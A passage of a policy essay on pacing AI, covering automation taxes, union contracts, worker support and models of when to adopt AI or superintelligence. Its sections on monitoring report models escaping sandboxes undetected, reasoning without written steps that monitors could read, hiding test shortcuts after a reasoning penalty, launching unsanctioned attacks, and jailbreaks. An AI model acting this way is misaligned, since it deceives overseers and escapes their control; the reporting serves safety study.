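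They calculated that the best combination would be taxes of about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, which would raise employment by 4% and make a separate automation tax unnecessary. If other taxes stayed as they were, the best automation tax would be about 10% and would raise employment by 1.1%. Removing the bias would therefore raise employment by more than three times as much as adding a tax to offset it.

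These estimates predate generative AI, which may be so cheap that a modest tax would hardly affect employers' decisions to automate. A 10% tax stops only automation that would save an employer less than about 10%. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year and software could do her job for $47,000, the tax would save her job. If the software costs $15,000, the tax would have to exceed 230% to save it. A 10% tax would then mainly raise money, about $1,500 a year for each job replaced.

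Ending the fast deductions would also have little direct effect on an insurer that rents its AI, because it deducts the subscription as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages. By replacing a clerk with AI, the insurer avoids payroll tax, which takes 7.65% of the salary from the employer and the same from the clerk, a total of $7,650 a year on a $50,000 salary.

Few governments have gone even this far. South Korea's much-cited "robot tax" of 2017 only reduced a tax credit for buying automation equipment, by up to two percentage points. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same year.

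Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that if engineers who automate jobs could instead invent tools that make workers more productive, a government has reason to steer their research towards those tools, even when taxes are ideal. It could do that with grants, without stopping anyone's work.

### How a tax inspector would tell replacement from assistance

In theory, an automation tax applies to machines that do tasks in which people have a comparative advantage, but no inspector can look up which tasks those are. Suppose 100 clerks each settle 2,000 claims a year, and their employer subscribes to an AI model. The model drafts letters for a clerk in the morning and settles simple claims on its own in the afternoon.

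The inspector could tax products sold as replacements for staff, but vendors that now advertise "AI employees" would avoid the tax by calling the same software "assistants".

A better test would be whether a person decided the claim. The inspector could demand the system's logs and tax every claim that no clerk had approved. The insurer could then keep five clerks to click "approve". Each would handle 40,000 claims a year, spending less than three minutes on each claim instead of nearly an hour. The insurer would pay no tax, although 95 jobs had gone. The government could require a minimum time for each review, but that would waste clerks' time on simple claims.

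Counting jobs is harder to evade, because employers already report wages to the government. The inspector could work out how many clerks the insurer used to need for the same number of claims, and tax it for each one missing. But suppose the AI only helps clerks work twice as fast. The insurer now needs only 50 of its 100 clerks, and the other 50 lose their jobs. If lower prices doubled the number of claims, all 100 would stay. Whether the software replaces or assists people therefore depends partly on demand from the insurer's customers, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the software.

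A tax on lost jobs would also penalise an insurer that needed fewer clerks because it had simplified its forms. Firms could avoid the tax by cutting staff before the base year, or by sending claims to a contractor that had never employed clerks. A start-up with no clerks to lose would pay nothing and could undercut firms that had kept some of theirs.

The tests that are hardest to evade thus also tax the largest amount of harmless activity. A government can avoid this problem by cutting payroll taxes and replacing the revenue with taxes on profits or capital in general. This helps less where AI is very cheap, but no inspector has to decide what the AI is doing. A flat charge on every claim, whether a clerk or an AI settles it, could pay for help for displaced clerks, though it would not discourage the insurer from replacing them.

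### Contracts that limit automation

Employers of American dockworkers have paid a charge on labour-saving technology since 1960. Shipping containers allowed companies to pack cargo far from the port, which eliminated much of the work on the docks. On the East and Gulf coasts, employers pay $3 for each ton of containerised cargo that union members did not pack. Under USMX's *Master Contract*, $2 goes to workers as extra pay and $1 to their health care. The charge is workable because it is fairly obvious who packed a container, and union members are there to check.

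The contract runs until September 30, 2030. It bans remotely operated cranes for unloading ships and fully automated terminals, meaning those "devoid of human interaction". An employer that wants other labour-saving technology must notify the union and negotiate for up to 120 days. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to binding arbitration, so the union can delay the technology but cannot always block it. A terminal that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day.

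The longshore contract requires at least one operator for each new yard crane while it is serving both trucks and ships. That is less labour than the work would need without semi-automation, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, and the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 such cranes to its 116. Automation therefore continues, but more slowly, and workers share in the gains. Top pay rises from $39 to $63 an hour over the contract. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly 99% of voting members approved it.

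On the West Coast, the dockworkers' union has allowed automated terminals since 2008 in return for better benefits. The employers' association, PMA (2025), cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. But the automated terminals may have taken cargo from the others. A union-commissioned study estimated that automation at two automated terminals had eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year.

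Hollywood's contracts limit how studios use AI but do not guarantee a number of jobs. After a five-month strike in 2023, screenwriters won rules that stop studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Their new contract keeps those rules until May 1, 2030. It also requires studios to notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI, and lets the union ask to discuss payment, according to a summary by the WGA, the screenwriters' union. There are fewer writing jobs because the industry has shrunk, according to the same summary, and the AI rules cannot prevent that. The actors' 2026 contract allows AI performers only if they bring "significant additional value" compared with a live actor, as *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports.

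Dockworkers got their terms because they can close the ports, as they did for three days in 2024. Claims clerks have no comparable power, and few belong to a union, so similar limits for them would have to come from legislators.

### Work reserved for people

Legislators have been most willing to reserve work for people when that also protects the public. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy but let therapists use it for paperwork. California allows health insurers to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another qualified professional makes the decision. This rule protects patients, but insurers can still automate approvals.

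Rules that look more like job protection have had less success. California's legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a human safety driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both bills. In September 2026 he signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law requires a person to confirm a dismissal, but it doesn't stop employers from automating the worker's job.

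Such limits can also last too long. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. The ban keeps attendants employed at motorists' expense, although other states found self-service safe long ago.

### Retraining, wage insurance and income support

Retraining has a mixed record. The largest American trial began in 2011 and randomly assigned jobseekers at 28 local agencies to different levels of help. One-to-one support from staff raised their earnings. Offering money for training as well had no clear additional effect over 30 months, partly because many people without the offer found training anyway. Smaller programmes that prepare people for particular jobs with local employers did much better, with earnings gains ranging from more than a tenth to about a third in four randomised trials. But these programmes select applicants who seem likely to succeed, so they might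 do worse if they had to accept everyone an insurer laid off.

The measured benefits of training also depend on how long researchers track workers. Benjamin Hyman, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied training under Trade Adjustment Assistance by comparing workers whose applications went to lenient officials with workers whose applications went to strict ones. Those who got training earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

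In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Hyman and three colleagues examined 1.6 million spells of publicly funded training between 2012 and 2023. They compared trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25% less than other workers did. Those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The overall gains are encouraging for a clerk who wants to retrain, but the smaller gains from training for AI-intensive work are a reason not to steer everyone into AI jobs. However, most of these people trained before ChatGPT existed, when employers still wanted many more office workers.

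Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. Until 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000. It covered half the drop in pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the cost. An earlier Canadian trial offered 75% of the drop and had little effect on how soon people found jobs, so the American result may not hold everywhere.

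A clerk whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 would lose $40,000 over two years, and this scheme would replace a quarter of that. Covering all 100 clerks in the earlier example would cost $1 million once, while their employer saves $4 million every year, so a more generous scheme is affordable. But wage insurance pays nothing to a 23-year-old who never got a first job, or to anyone who loses a job and can't find another.

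Income support is the only one of these that helps when there are no jobs to go to. American unemployment insurance typically replaces less than half of a worker's pay, for up to 26 weeks in most states. Larger and longer payments would reduce hardship. They would also lead people to work less, though perhaps not by much. In a trial that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

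### A public share of AI companies

In June 2026, Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

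That is small compensation for a clerk who has lost $20,000 a year. The same $350 billion would fully cover such a loss for 17.5 million workers, more than a tenth of the American workforce. But equal payments are simpler, because nobody has to prove that AI took their job. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, and economists found that the payments did not reduce total employment, though more people worked part-time.

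A fund of this kind would serve as insurance, since its shares should gain value if AI replaces many people. For the same reason, it would give the public a financial interest in faster automation. Sanders wants a seven-member commission to use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions, and says Americans must be able to slow AI down. His fund could therefore restrict research from inside the companies.

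Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. Established companies could not easily avoid a one-time tax on existing stock, but a start-up might leave before its sales reached $200 million. Investors might also expect a second tax. The bill had no cosponsors when Fortune (2026) covered it in June, and it too will lapse in January.

The general idea has wider support. President Trump has proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, though the White House has not said how large the stakes would be. Altman has called for a public wealth fund, and Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a basic income, Quartz (2026) reported.

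### What could start within a year

Layoff notice rules are the furthest along, and even they take some preparation. When California was considering a broader version of SB 951, the state's employment department estimated that setup would cost $1.8 million and warned that the computer work could interfere with a January 2027 start (California Legislature, *SB 951*, 2026).

Congress could change payroll taxes and equipment deductions within a year, because the IRS already administers both. It could also revive wage insurance, which the Labor Department ran for nearly two decades. If only workers displaced by AI qualified, officials would have the difficult task of determining whether AI caused each job loss. Covering everyone who loses a job would cost more but could start much sooner.

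Governments can provide cash even faster. In March 2020, Congress raised unemployment benefits within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. But it had to give every recipient the same extra $600 a week, because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. Some people waited months for their money.

Other protections need institutions that do not exist yet. An automation tax would need inspectors with access to companies' AI logs. Sanders's fund would need a new commission, valuations of private companies and probably several years of court cases. Good large-scale retraining would need teachers, and employers willing to hire the people they train. The dockworkers' and screenwriters' contracts are settled until 2030, so their unions have limited room to renegotiate if AI improves faster than they expected.

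A halt to AI research could allow time to create the worker protections that take longer to set up. The quicker measures are held up mainly by a lack of votes in Congress and, until January 2029, by a president who opposes new rules for AI.

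## Whether preparation can come before deployment

A halt gives people time to prepare, but some preparations depend on knowing what the new technology will do. A government can hire inspectors or fund unemployment insurance at any time, but to design a retraining course it has to know which jobs will grow, and it may not learn that until employers are using the technology.

### The Collingridge dilemma

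David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, a government could easily change how it develops but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. Once the harm is obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One of his examples was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the more serious problems, they had built towns around cars.

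Collingridge thought that societies could ease the dilemma by choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. He advised keeping alternatives available and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. For an insurer, this could mean keeping enough experienced clerks to process claims by hand if its AI system fails. For a government, it could mean discouraging companies from releasing their strongest models for download, because a company cannot recall copies that other people have made. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company could do so because the models ran on computers it controlled.

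This advice makes waiting less necessary, but it doesn't settle how long to wait. Two economic models give nearly opposite answers.

### If time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) considers a new technology that any industry can adopt and that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may also be dangerous, in which case a disaster such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks will eventually strike the industries using it, and some of them will be unable to switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

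In simplified notation, an industry should adopt the technology when:

extra output this year > *p* × λ × *s* × *H*

Here *p* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, *s* is the chance of being unable to switch back, and *H* is the total cost of being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman start with *p* at 20%, λ at 5% and *s* at 50%, whose product is 0.5%. If being stuck would cost an industry $10 billion, the industry should wait to adopt the technology until it would add $50 million a year to output. After 20 years without a disaster, *p* falls to about 8%, so $21 million a year is enough.

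But *H* rises above $10 billion as the technology improves, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The paper therefore concludes that society should often adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. The table applies the paper's formula to two cases. In both, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one starts out equally good.

| Industries that should have adopted it | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
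|---|---|---|
| The safest one | After 18 years | After 9 years |
| Half of them | After 35 years | After 48 years |
| All of them | After 43 years | After 59 years |

A technology that improves faster is worth using sooner in the safest industry, where a disaster would do no more damage than the value of the technology's output. In most other industries, the possible damage grows so quickly that it is better to wait. Waiting also gives up relatively little, since most of the technology's benefits would come far in the future.

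Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or letting the safest industries adopt it freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. The exact dates mean little, because they depend on assumptions such as the initial 20%, which is simply twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

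Even the general conclusion depends on how people learn about the danger. In this model, evidence arrives at the same rate whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this mostly for simplicity and concede that early adoption might help people learn. The technology in the model also keeps improving while industries wait, so the model supports slower adoption without any halt to research.

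### If use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In his model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose a claims system would save an insurer $4 million a year, but there is a 50% chance that it would wrongly reject valid claims and cost customers $8.5 million a year. On average the harm is $4.25 million, which is more than the saving, so a regulator who could never learn more should forbid the system. But a year of full use would show whether the harm is real. Counting two years equally, the value of trying the system is:

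*b* − *pd* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Here *b* is the yearly saving, *p* is the probability of harm and *d* is its yearly cost. The expected loss in the first year is $250,000. In the second year, there is an even chance that the system has proved harmless and saves another $4 million. Otherwise, the regulator switches it off. The expected gain over both years is $1.75 million.

The best choice changes if the insurer can't switch back, or if a laboratory test could reveal the harm instead.

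| How people learn about the harm | Whether the insurer can switch back | Best choice in the first year | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't learn | Either | Don't use the system | None |
| By using the system | Yes | Use it for all claims | $1.75 million |
| By using the system | No | Use it for 44% of claims | $0.19 million |
| From a perfect one-year laboratory test | Either | Wait for the result | $2 million |

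A trial can therefore be worthwhile even when it is partly irreversible, but it should be smaller. The chance to learn also gives optimists a reason to start smaller. If the chance of harm were 40%, an insurer that could neither learn nor switch back should use the system for all its claims, because the expected harm would be only $3.4 million. If using the system would reveal the harm, the insurer should start with two-thirds of the claims and automate the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

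Gans calls the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because the evidence is gathered without anyone adopting the technology. Whether to start adoption early therefore depends largely on whether laboratory tests could reveal the harm. Gans thinks such tests work well for products such as medicines, which behave much the same in a test as in ordinary use. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a short test might show that AI makes students less motivated, but end before they begin using it to learn in new ways.

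### Preparing for job losses

Job losses are hard to study in a laboratory because they depend on what employers and customers do. Predictions based only on the technology have a poor record. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read medical scans better than they could. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, and the country would have been short of radiologists if they had followed Hinton's advice.

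Income insurance doesn't depend on predicting which occupations will shrink, because it can pay anyone who loses a job. Governments can also set rules on layoff notices and start recording workers' occupations before they have that information. They can hire teachers and find classrooms early too, which would shorten the queue for retraining, but they should choose most courses later.

Gans recommends investing in social security and education in advance, as insurance against harm from AI. These investments also make it less important to know exactly what the harm will be. If they reduced the possible harm in the insurer's case from $8.5 million to $7.5 million, the system would be worth using from the start, even if nobody could learn anything from the first year.

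A government learns little about a technology's effect on jobs by trying it unless someone records that effect. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) predicts that the effects of AI-controlled robots will be hard to see, because robots will often replace tasks within jobs instead of whole jobs. Without better records of workers' occupations, AI could become widespread in American workplaces and state governments would still learn very little about how it affects jobs.

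Gans's case for early adoption is also stronger for an insurer than for its clerks. The insurer can cancel an AI subscription within months, but rebuilding a claims department whose staff had found other work would take longer, and a clerk unemployed for two years would not get those years back. The sensible order is to set up income support and better records first, then let employers adopt AI and watch what happens. This does not require halting research, though slower adoption would help if the support were not ready.

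### Preparing for failures of control

Governments can also do a lot about safety before they see the next model. They can give a regulator the power to stop a training run, require companies to report incidents, and train inspectors. Building this capacity takes time. Britain announced the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in spring 2023, and the institute reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It was still learning in July 2026, when its misconfigured tests led to attacks on real targets.

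Researchers usually have to test a particular model to find out how it fails. In September 2026 the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Anyone who had tested only the earlier models would have underestimated how often Astra did this.

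Yet these were simulations, so the institute did not need millions of people to use Astra first. Researchers can gather evidence about safety between training and release, but evidence about jobs mostly comes after adoption. Testing can also do harm, as it did in July, so laboratories need better isolation before they test stronger models.

Learning by use is a bad way to find out whether an AI system would take control from people, because they could not switch it off afterwards. Gans's model can represent such a takeover as a very large, irreversible harm. If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the technology's yearly benefit, the model implies that the technology should not be used at all once the chance of harm exceeds about 0.12%. Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in the next year is more than 80 times that threshold. But Gans was writing about the AI of 2024,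 and he associated catastrophic risks with more general systems.

### Whether understanding is catching up

Waiting makes AI safer only if people use the time to learn how to control it. In 2026, the evidence on monitoring, an important part of control, was mostly discouraging.

Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning, and to block anything harmful. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how this oversight might weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported the AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The experts' warning was useful, but it did not fully prepare the institute for the speed of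 the change.

The institute tested how well models can solve mathematics problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor no reasoning to read. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take about six minutes.

In another test, researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. With its safeguards turned off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required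 the most complicated actions.

These results show what models can do when instructed, and the institute has no figures on how often they evade monitors in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

A mistake at Google showed how a safety measure can make a problem harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as cheating a test instead of solving the problem. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. By the end, the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions had risen by 26%, the latter according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

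The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

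Other safeguards have improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried. Progress may be easier on jailbreaks because testers can tell at once whether one has worked, whereas they may see no sign that a model has hidden a shortcut.

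Protection against misuse has clearly improved, but at the current pace of development, monitoring is falling further behind as models become more capable. The monitoring gap matters more than misuse to people who fear losing control of AI.

### Whether a halt would leave researchers enough to study

The strongest argument against a halt to training is that some problems appear only in strong models, and a halt would give researchers more time but no stronger models. Researchers could not have obtained the December results during a six-month pause in 2023, because no model at the time could do so much reasoning without writing it down. Safety researchers might spend a halt perfecting a monitor that works on today's models but fails on the first one trained afterwards.

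However, researchers are far from understanding the models they already have. Many monitoring techniques are new, and "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood", according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). In late October, almost three months after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, the institute published its investigation of why the model had done so. By early December it was reporting results for Mythos 5.2. At that pace, investigators barely have time to explain one model's behaviour before they have to test the next.

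Useful safety research doesn't always need the strongest models either. Google learned about the hidden shortcuts from a small training run that was not part of any product. Researchers could repeat that experiment with different penalties and models during a halt that allowed small training runs.

A halt would probably help most at first, while researchers worked through a backlog of questions about existing models. It would help less once they had answered the questions they could answer by studying those models, because they would then need a stronger model to check whether their methods still worked. This is a reason to follow a halt with one cautious increase in capability instead of a return to full speed.

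*OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026) summarises an Axios report that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested keeping unreleased frontier models inside the companies, or even pausing further training. Keeping the models inside would give safety researchers stronger systems to study without exposing the public to their everyday use. It would not prevent a model from escaping during testing, and it would help outside researchers only if the companies gave them access.

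Any halt would also need people and money to do the research. Gans argues that a government that chooses delay should make sure the necessary learning takes place. Otherwise companies could spend the time improving their products and algorithms, and know little more about safety at the end. Public funding is still small. In February 2026, an alignment research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced its first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million, according to AISI. That is less than the cost of one large training run. During a halt to training, companies could lend safety researchers some of their idle chips. A moratorium on new data centres would not free any chips, because it would not stop training.

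## What delay would cost and what it would buy

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other diseases. Even if researchers use a halt well to work on safety, some people may die during it whom more capable AI would have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs such deaths against the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and concludes that a long wait is seldom worthwhile. His conclusion depends heavily on counting only people who are alive now and on assuming that a superintelligence that works as intended would let them live for centuries.

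### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery that may kill the patient, who will die of her disease without it.

In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now, meaning that it puts the system to full use, or never does. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

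(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. The limit is that high mostly because the calculation assumes superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk, and he says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

A government is more likely to face a choice between launching now and waiting another year. A simplified calculation shows how much the year would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to justify the wait. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 0.76% of the world's population each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a successful launch would save everyone still alive.

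Out of every 100,000 people, 760 would die during the year of delay. On average, a fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the delay leads to 608 additional deaths. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point saves nearly 1,000 lives. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, from 20% to below 19.4%.

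Bostrom's model works in much the same way, but the risk falls by a constant proportion each year as safety research progresses. The best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is today's risk and *r* is the rate at which it falls. He sets the yearly death rate at 1/40 before a successful launch (*m*₀) and 1/1,400 after it (*m*₁). If the result is negative, launching at once is best under the model. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. By then the risk has dropped only to 18.6%, but waiting longer would lose more years of life than it saved.

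Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year.

These results depend heavily on the death rate of 1 in 40. That rate gives the right average lifespan but implies that 2.5% of people die next year. The real figure is 0.76%, because most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old. With that figure, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years in the first example instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as these people aged. But eight months is far too short, even if the only aim is to give existing people more years of life.

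### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, keeping the earlier ones as he adds each new one. Many people care less about the distant future, so he first discounts the value of future life by 3% a year. Centuries of extra life then count for much less, and the best wait becomes longer. Next, he supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, so waiting means giving up more. Finally, he allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, since few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

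| Risk today, and how fast it falls | Years of life only | With discounting | With better lives too | With caution too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% a year | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 20%, halving each year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
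| 50%, falling by 1% a year | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

The best wait is usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and falls slowly. Even the cautious version involves a lot of danger. In the fourth row, the launch comes after 8.4 years and has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

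Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so it is unclear which row is closest to reality. In his introduction to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

### Hurrying to the capability, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone puts it to full use. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their research.

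In one of his scenarios, developers are five years from building such a system, and the risk falls by 5% a year until they do. Once the system exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for almost four months and 25% for the following year, before progress slows again. Five years of research beforehand would reduce a 20% risk to 15.5%, while the first 1.3 years of research on the finished system would reduce the same 20% risk to 10.5%.

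If the risk starts at 50% in this scenario, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. A planner who could also speed up development would skip the five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom's summary of this advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing the system quickly and then pausing.

He also models safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This favours a conditional restriction over a pause of fixed length, as long as the system can't recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

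Bostrom thinks an early pause could backfire. People might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered, or a short moratorium might gradually become permanent. But a late pause is hard to time, and Jack Clark suggests in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to carry out the pause.

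The plan also depends on a system being harmless until people release it, but unreleased models took part in the attacks of July 2026. A superintelligence that escaped from its developer's computers would end the pause before researchers had learned much. Stronger models also may not be easier to study, since frontier models became harder to monitor during 2026.

### If lives do not get longer, or future people count

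Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on his two main choices. The table returns to the basic version of his model, in which the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first wait comes from Bostrom, a LessWrong commenter calculated the fifth, and the others follow from Bostrom's formulas.

| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence raises life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | 8 months |
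| It raises life expectancy to only 60 years | 11 years |
| It adds no years but makes life twice as good | 7 years |
| It adds no years and makes life no better | Never launch |
| People give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations | 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival matters, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year | 29 years |

Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little. If humanity's survival is all that counts, a year's delay has to lower the 20% risk by only 0.08 percentage points to be justified, instead of 0.6. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on this view if they made extinction less likely.

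The fifth row is a compromise between the two views. The commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found that it would still give existing people a life expectancy of 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 under the best plan for them alone. If they were willing to give up half their life expectancy, they should wait at least 28 years in every case that Bostrom's basic model covers.

Other commenters objected that Bostrom never estimates the chance of long lives without superintelligence. He does calculate that if ordinary medicine nearly stopped people dying during the pause, the best pause for an existing system with an 80% risk would grow from 6.3 to 18 years. Bostrom replied to the objection that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but that progress has been slow. Specialised models might speed it up if a halt didn't cover them.

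### Who takes the risk

Bostrom's calculation is for an average person, but whether delay is in someone's interest depends partly on their age. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year. By the simplified calculation, a year's delay is good for her if it lowers the 20% risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year would need a reduction of at least four points.

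Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off is therefore a reason to hurry. He also thinks love within families makes little difference overall, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake.

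The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, found the paper alarming. He objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper measures people's well-being and ignores most of their preferences, including his own concern for future generations. Bostrom states that he is examining only one moral view. Häggström calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to defend it.

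Häggström's strongest objection is that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued similarly on LessWrong that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That justifies doing the calculation, but the comparison is still misleading because a patient risks only her own life and can refuse the operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's life.

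Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to leaving out future people. He compared the paper to advice for someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others die. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that a view that leaves out future people could form part of a better moral view, but that he wouldn't endorse it overall. He replied to Habryka that governments behave more as if only current citizens mattered than as if all possible future people mattered equally.

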